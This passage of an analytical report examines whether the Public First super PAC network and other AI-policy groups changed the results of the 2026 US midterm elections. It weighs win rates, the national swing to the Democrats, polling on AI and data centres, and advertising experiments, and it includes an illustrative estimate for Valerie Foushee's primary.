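| A candidate won a seat, including Rutinel and Wiener and counting Bores's loss | 10 of 15 | 67% |
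| The network's preferred side won a race in which it reported spending | 9 of 14 | 64% |
| A directly supported candidate won a seat, counting Bores's loss | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| Bloomberg's count | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| The preferred candidate won a contested general election, including Rutinel | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The count by race is the most useful single figure for the network's candidate spending. It includes the contest against Evans without treating the defeat of a candidate the network opposed as a failure, counts the two efforts in Florida's 25th District only once, and excludes Wiener. However, it gives a $263,000 effort in Pennsylvania the same weight as the New York primary.

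The network's record is much worse when measured by money. About three-quarters of its candidate spending went into races that its side eventually lost, mostly because of Bores. Excluding New York, the share was about 45 per cent, which is close to White's finding that half of Fairshake's spending had backed losing candidates.

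## Whether the support changed any results

No public evidence shows that the Public First network changed the result of a general election in 2026. In November, the wins and losses of the candidates it backed mostly followed a national swing to the Democrats. The network is more likely to have changed the result of Valerie Foushee's North Carolina primary, which she won by so few votes that even a weak advertising effect could have been enough.

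### Why a win rate does not measure influence

The network's money elected a candidate only if that candidate would have lost without it. A win rate doesn't show how many of the winners would have lost, because no one can observe the same races without the money.

Groups often support candidates who are already likely to win. Across all 2026 primaries, only 54 per cent of outside money backed the eventual nominee, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026). All of the Public First network's primary money was on the winning side, except what it spent on Alex Bores. It is more likely that the network chose its races carefully than that its advertisements worked unusually well. Kevin Hern, for example, won his Oklahoma nomination without a runoff and then ran in one of the most Republican states. White calls the cryptocurrency industry's version of this strategy "back the winners"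 and says its super PACs use it to buy or reward loyalty as well as to improve their record.

Other groups usually spend on the same candidates. The network spent $263,000 supporting Pete Ricketts in his Nebraska primary, but the crypto super PAC Fellowship spent $350,000 supporting him in the same contest, and Fairshake spent far more in the general election. If outside money helped Ricketts, most of that help came from the crypto industry.

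A national swing can also decide many races at once, whatever any one group does. Carlos De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer both lost Texas House seats that their party had drawn to win. On the same day, Democrat James Talarico won the state's Senate race by 55 per cent to 43, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), with nearly all votes counted. Hispanic voters across the country favoured Democratic House candidates by 62 per cent to 35, which was especially damaging for a Republican running in the San Antonio area. The two defeats are therefore weak evidence of whether the network's advertisements were effective.

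### The swing to the Democrats

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They had gained seven Senate seats by the morning after the election, and they flipped more than 40 House seats, according to Gage.

Voters' main reasons had little to do with AI. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 midterm voters for Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Respondents chose the five issues that mattered most to their vote for Congress. Inflation and the cost of living came first, at 60 per cent, followed by jobs and the economy (39 per cent), healthcare (34 per cent), and Social Security and government corruption (33 per cent each). Asked what message they wanted to send, 27 per cent called for change and 24 per cent gave an answer opposing Trump.

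Less partisan sources agree on the main points. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that most voters in the AP Voter Poll seemed exhausted and exasperated by the president. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about the economy and strongly preferred Democrats on that issue.

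Spending by the main House super PACs shows how large the swing was. HMP, which supports Democrats, had 91 per cent of its general election spending on the winning side, while its Republican counterpart, CLF, had 4 per cent. CLF spent $221.5 million in 53 decided races, more than eight times what the Public First network spent on candidates all year. Campaigning skill is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since Republicans were losing contested seats almost everywhere.

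### Backed candidates and others like them

One way to allow for the swing is to compare a backed candidate with members of the same party who ran in similar seats without the network's help. Pennsylvania offers the best comparison. The network spent $263,250 on Bob Brooks in the 7th District primary, and he went on to unseat the Republican Ryan Mackenzie. Three other Pennsylvania Republicans, Rob Bresnahan, Brian Fitzpatrick and Scott Perry, also lost their House seats, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The network reported no spending in those three races. Brooks's victory therefore looks like part of a statewide pattern, although the network may have helped him become the nominee.

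In Ohio, similarly, Brian Poindexter won a Republican-held House seat with the network's support, but Mike Carey, a Republican in another Ohio district, lost his seat without its involvement. Manny Rutinel's victory in Colorado is slightly stronger evidence that the network made a difference, because it spent directly against his opponent, Gabe Evans. But the $599,445 it spent was modest for a contested House race. HMP alone spent an average of $4.8 million per race in its 57 decided races.

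The network's Republicans did about as badly as their party. One of the five in contested seats won, which is slightly better than CLF's 4 per cent, but the two records are not directly comparable because CLF's figure is based on money rather than races.

That one winner, Ricketts, did better than several other Republican Senate candidates. Republicans lost in Kansas, Iowa and South Carolina, which usually elect them. His record on AI chip exports might have helped, but his opponent was an independent rather than a Democrat, and the network had stopped advertising for him months before the election.

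A proper comparison would measure how far each district shifted from its 2024 result and subtract the average shift in similar districts. If the network's candidates consistently beat that average, the candidates' policies or the network's advertising might be the reason. No published analysis has made this comparison for the network, and redrawn boundaries would make it difficult in Texas and Alabama. Because only seven supported candidates were in contested seats, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

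### What the other AI groups' records add

Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general election races that Gage says it chose. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a super PAC led by Democratic strategists, both campaign against the AI industry. Between them, they opposed 11 general election candidates, all of whom lost.

The 11 targets were ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, mostly in competitive seats, in an election where such candidates usually lost. If each of the nine had a 90 per cent chance of losing without the groups' spending, all nine would still have lost about 39 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because a national swing affects all the races at once. Gage also warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the groups' money from that of the national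 swing.

Their record also overlaps with Leading the Future's. According to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026), Guardrails Alliance chose to oppose Aaron Flint in Montana, Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez in California because Leading the Future had backed them. It also opposed Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, another candidate Leading the Future had backed. Each of these four candidates' defeats counts as a loss for Leading the Future and a win for Guardrails Alliance, so the two records are not separate evidence of a backlash against AI money.

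Gomez is the exception, because a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain his defeat. He was a sitting Democrat who lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres. AI money may have hurt him, but the general desire for change that Xu and colleagues found may have hurt him too.

The three losing candidates Gage lists for Leading the Future were all Republicans, and so was Feely. Leading the Future also supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who beat a Republican in Florida. In contested races between the two parties, both AI networks did better with Democrats than with Republicans, although they disagree about how to regulate AI. The national swing is a simpler explanation for this than their policies.

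### What voters said about AI

The most quoted evidence that AI mattered is an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called it a crucial or major factor in their vote. Gage describes the poll's subject as "AI and data centers", but Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes it as "AI data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses the narrower phrase for its own exit polls, in which the share was also above half. If the narrower phrase is right, most of these voters were probably thinking about buildings and electricity bills, not the safety testing of frontier models.

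CBS News reported that data centres were not the most important issue. Very few people put AI first in polls that made them choose between issues. In an NBC News poll in October, 3 per cent named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

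These figures can all be right, because a voter can call data centres a major factor, say the same of healthcare and corruption, and still choose the cost of living when allowed only one answer. Reason argues that concerns about data centres and the cost of living overlap, since voters mainly object that data centres could raise electricity prices. On that view, the 3 per cent figure understates how much data centres mattered.

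But an issue can matter to people without changing how they vote. CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centres backed Democrats, and that most Republicans also opposed having one built nearby but still voted for Republican candidates.

Local ballot measures are better evidence of what people wanted, because voters could vote on data centres without choosing a party. The side opposed to data centres won on 40 of 41 of these measures. This shows strong opposition to construction, but opposing it is not one of Public First Action's four priorities.

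Candidates' results are harder to interpret. Newsweek had rated every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI "booster", and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were boosters. That is weak evidence that supporting the industry hurt them without the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats for comparison. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too.

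Evidence pointing the other way has a similar flaw. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests the subject no longer set Democrats apart once Republicans also turned against data centres. Democrats may also have used these advertisements most in difficult districts, where they would have received fewer votes anyway.

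### What experiments find about political advertising

Researchers avoid many of these problems in field experiments by choosing at random who receives a campaign message. Any later difference in voting between people who received the message and people who didn't is therefore probably due to the message.

*The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 such experiments, most of which tested letters, phone calls and visits rather than television. Its best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. It did find persuasive effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to decide.

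Television ads can have a larger effect, but it may not last. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign, which let them randomly vary when and how heavily it advertised in different parts of the state. The heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five percentage points in the week it ran, but most of that gain soon disappeared.

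Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck found smaller effects in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). They ran 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, showing about 34,000 people either political advertisements or an unrelated advertisement. On average, a political advertisement moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. The candidates were unusually famous, though, so viewers had little left to learn about them.

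Advertising probably has a larger effect for lesser-known politicians. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared election results and television advertising from 2000 to 2018 and found much larger effects in races below the presidency. The study was observational, but it covered elections at many levels, including House races.

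This research suggests that the Public First network spent its money where it was most likely to affect the results. About 96 per cent went into primaries and runoffs, where voters could not use party labels to tell the candidates apart and often knew little about them.

### An estimate for Foushee's primary

Foushee's lead of just over 1,000 votes makes it possible to calculate how effective the network's $1.62 million would have had to be. The estimate below uses these assumptions:

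- 100,000 people voted in the primary. This is a round number for illustration, not the official count.
- The advertisements reached 60 per cent of them, or 60,000 people.
- Every vote the advertisements won for Foushee would otherwise have gone to her main opponent, Nida Allam. Each one therefore changed the gap between them by two votes.

| Assumed effect on the voters reached | Votes gained | Change in Foushee's lead | Enough to decide the race? |
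|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the average general election experiment | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0.7 points, the average in the 2016 survey experiments | 420 | 840 | Just short |
| 2 points, less than half the peak in the Texas experiment | 1,200 | 2,400 | Yes |

The network needed to win over about 500 of Allam's voters, or 0.83% of the people it reached. With 150,000 voters and the same share reached, 0.56% would have been enough. If the extra votes came from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, each would have changed the lead by one vote instead of two, so the advertisements would have had to be twice as effective.

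An effect of 0.83 points is plausible for heavy advertising in a House primary, especially in the last weeks, when the effect had little time to fade. But the advertising also let Allam spend the end of her campaign telling voters that AI money was behind Foushee, and any votes she gained that way would reduce the network's net effect. If her message moved the same 60,000 people 0.3 points toward her, an initial effect of 0.7 points would shrink to 0.4, and the change in Foushee's lead would fall from 840 votes to 480.

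The network's money may have decided this primary, but nobody can tell from the result. AI policy might not have been very different if Allam had won, since she wanted a moratorium on data centres and campaigned against the industry's influence.

### Claims of victory

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the AI industry. Gage quotes Brad Carson as telling Politico, "We showed our might."

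But the network took no part in the South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina races that Leading the Future lost, so it cannot take credit for those defeats. Carson's claim fits the network's fundraising better than its results, because most of its candidate spending went to Bores, who lost.

Leading the Future did not concede the argument, telling Politico that it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". Some of the industry's leaders had already expressed doubts. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

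Guardrails Alliance drew a different lesson and said it wanted to make AI money "politically toxic". Doing so could also hurt the Public First network, because much of the network's publicly identified money comes from Anthropic and its employees.

### Effects other than votes

A political group can be influential without deciding an election, for instance by making opponents afraid to attack its allies or by persuading candidates to take up its issue.

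Leading the Future did become more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million across its network, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article by two campaigners, says the network pulled back because it feared that its support would hurt candidates. If so, it was worried about voters' reactions rather than Public First's money. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers, and credits Guardrails Alliance with helping to organise such workers. There is no publicly known case of Leading the Future sparing a candidate because Public First might respond.

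Candidates talked more about AI as the year went on. Bores told The Intercept that the money spent on his primary "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He has an interest in believing this, but the race did bring national attention to a New York AI safety law that few people outside the state would otherwise have heard of.

Most of the later discussion was about data centres rather than the network's support. Democrats ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia with platforms that took a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". Mills reported that they felt the world was changing too fast and that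 they had less control over it. Local building projects and rising bills explain this mood better than the network's advertising does, because its House advertisements seldom mentioned AI.

The network may have had more effect on politicians than on voters. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress depends on lawmakers' fear of it, and that its losses in 2026 gave them less reason to fear it. Public First's reputation could likewise suffer from Bores's defeat or benefit from Evans's, even if its money decided neither race.

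Votes in the next Congress could provide some evidence. Hern and Celeste Maloy, both Republicans, voted for the 2025 bill containing the moratorium. If either opposed a similar measure in 2027, the network's support might have changed their position, but they might equally be responding to constituents who had spent a year complaining about data centres.
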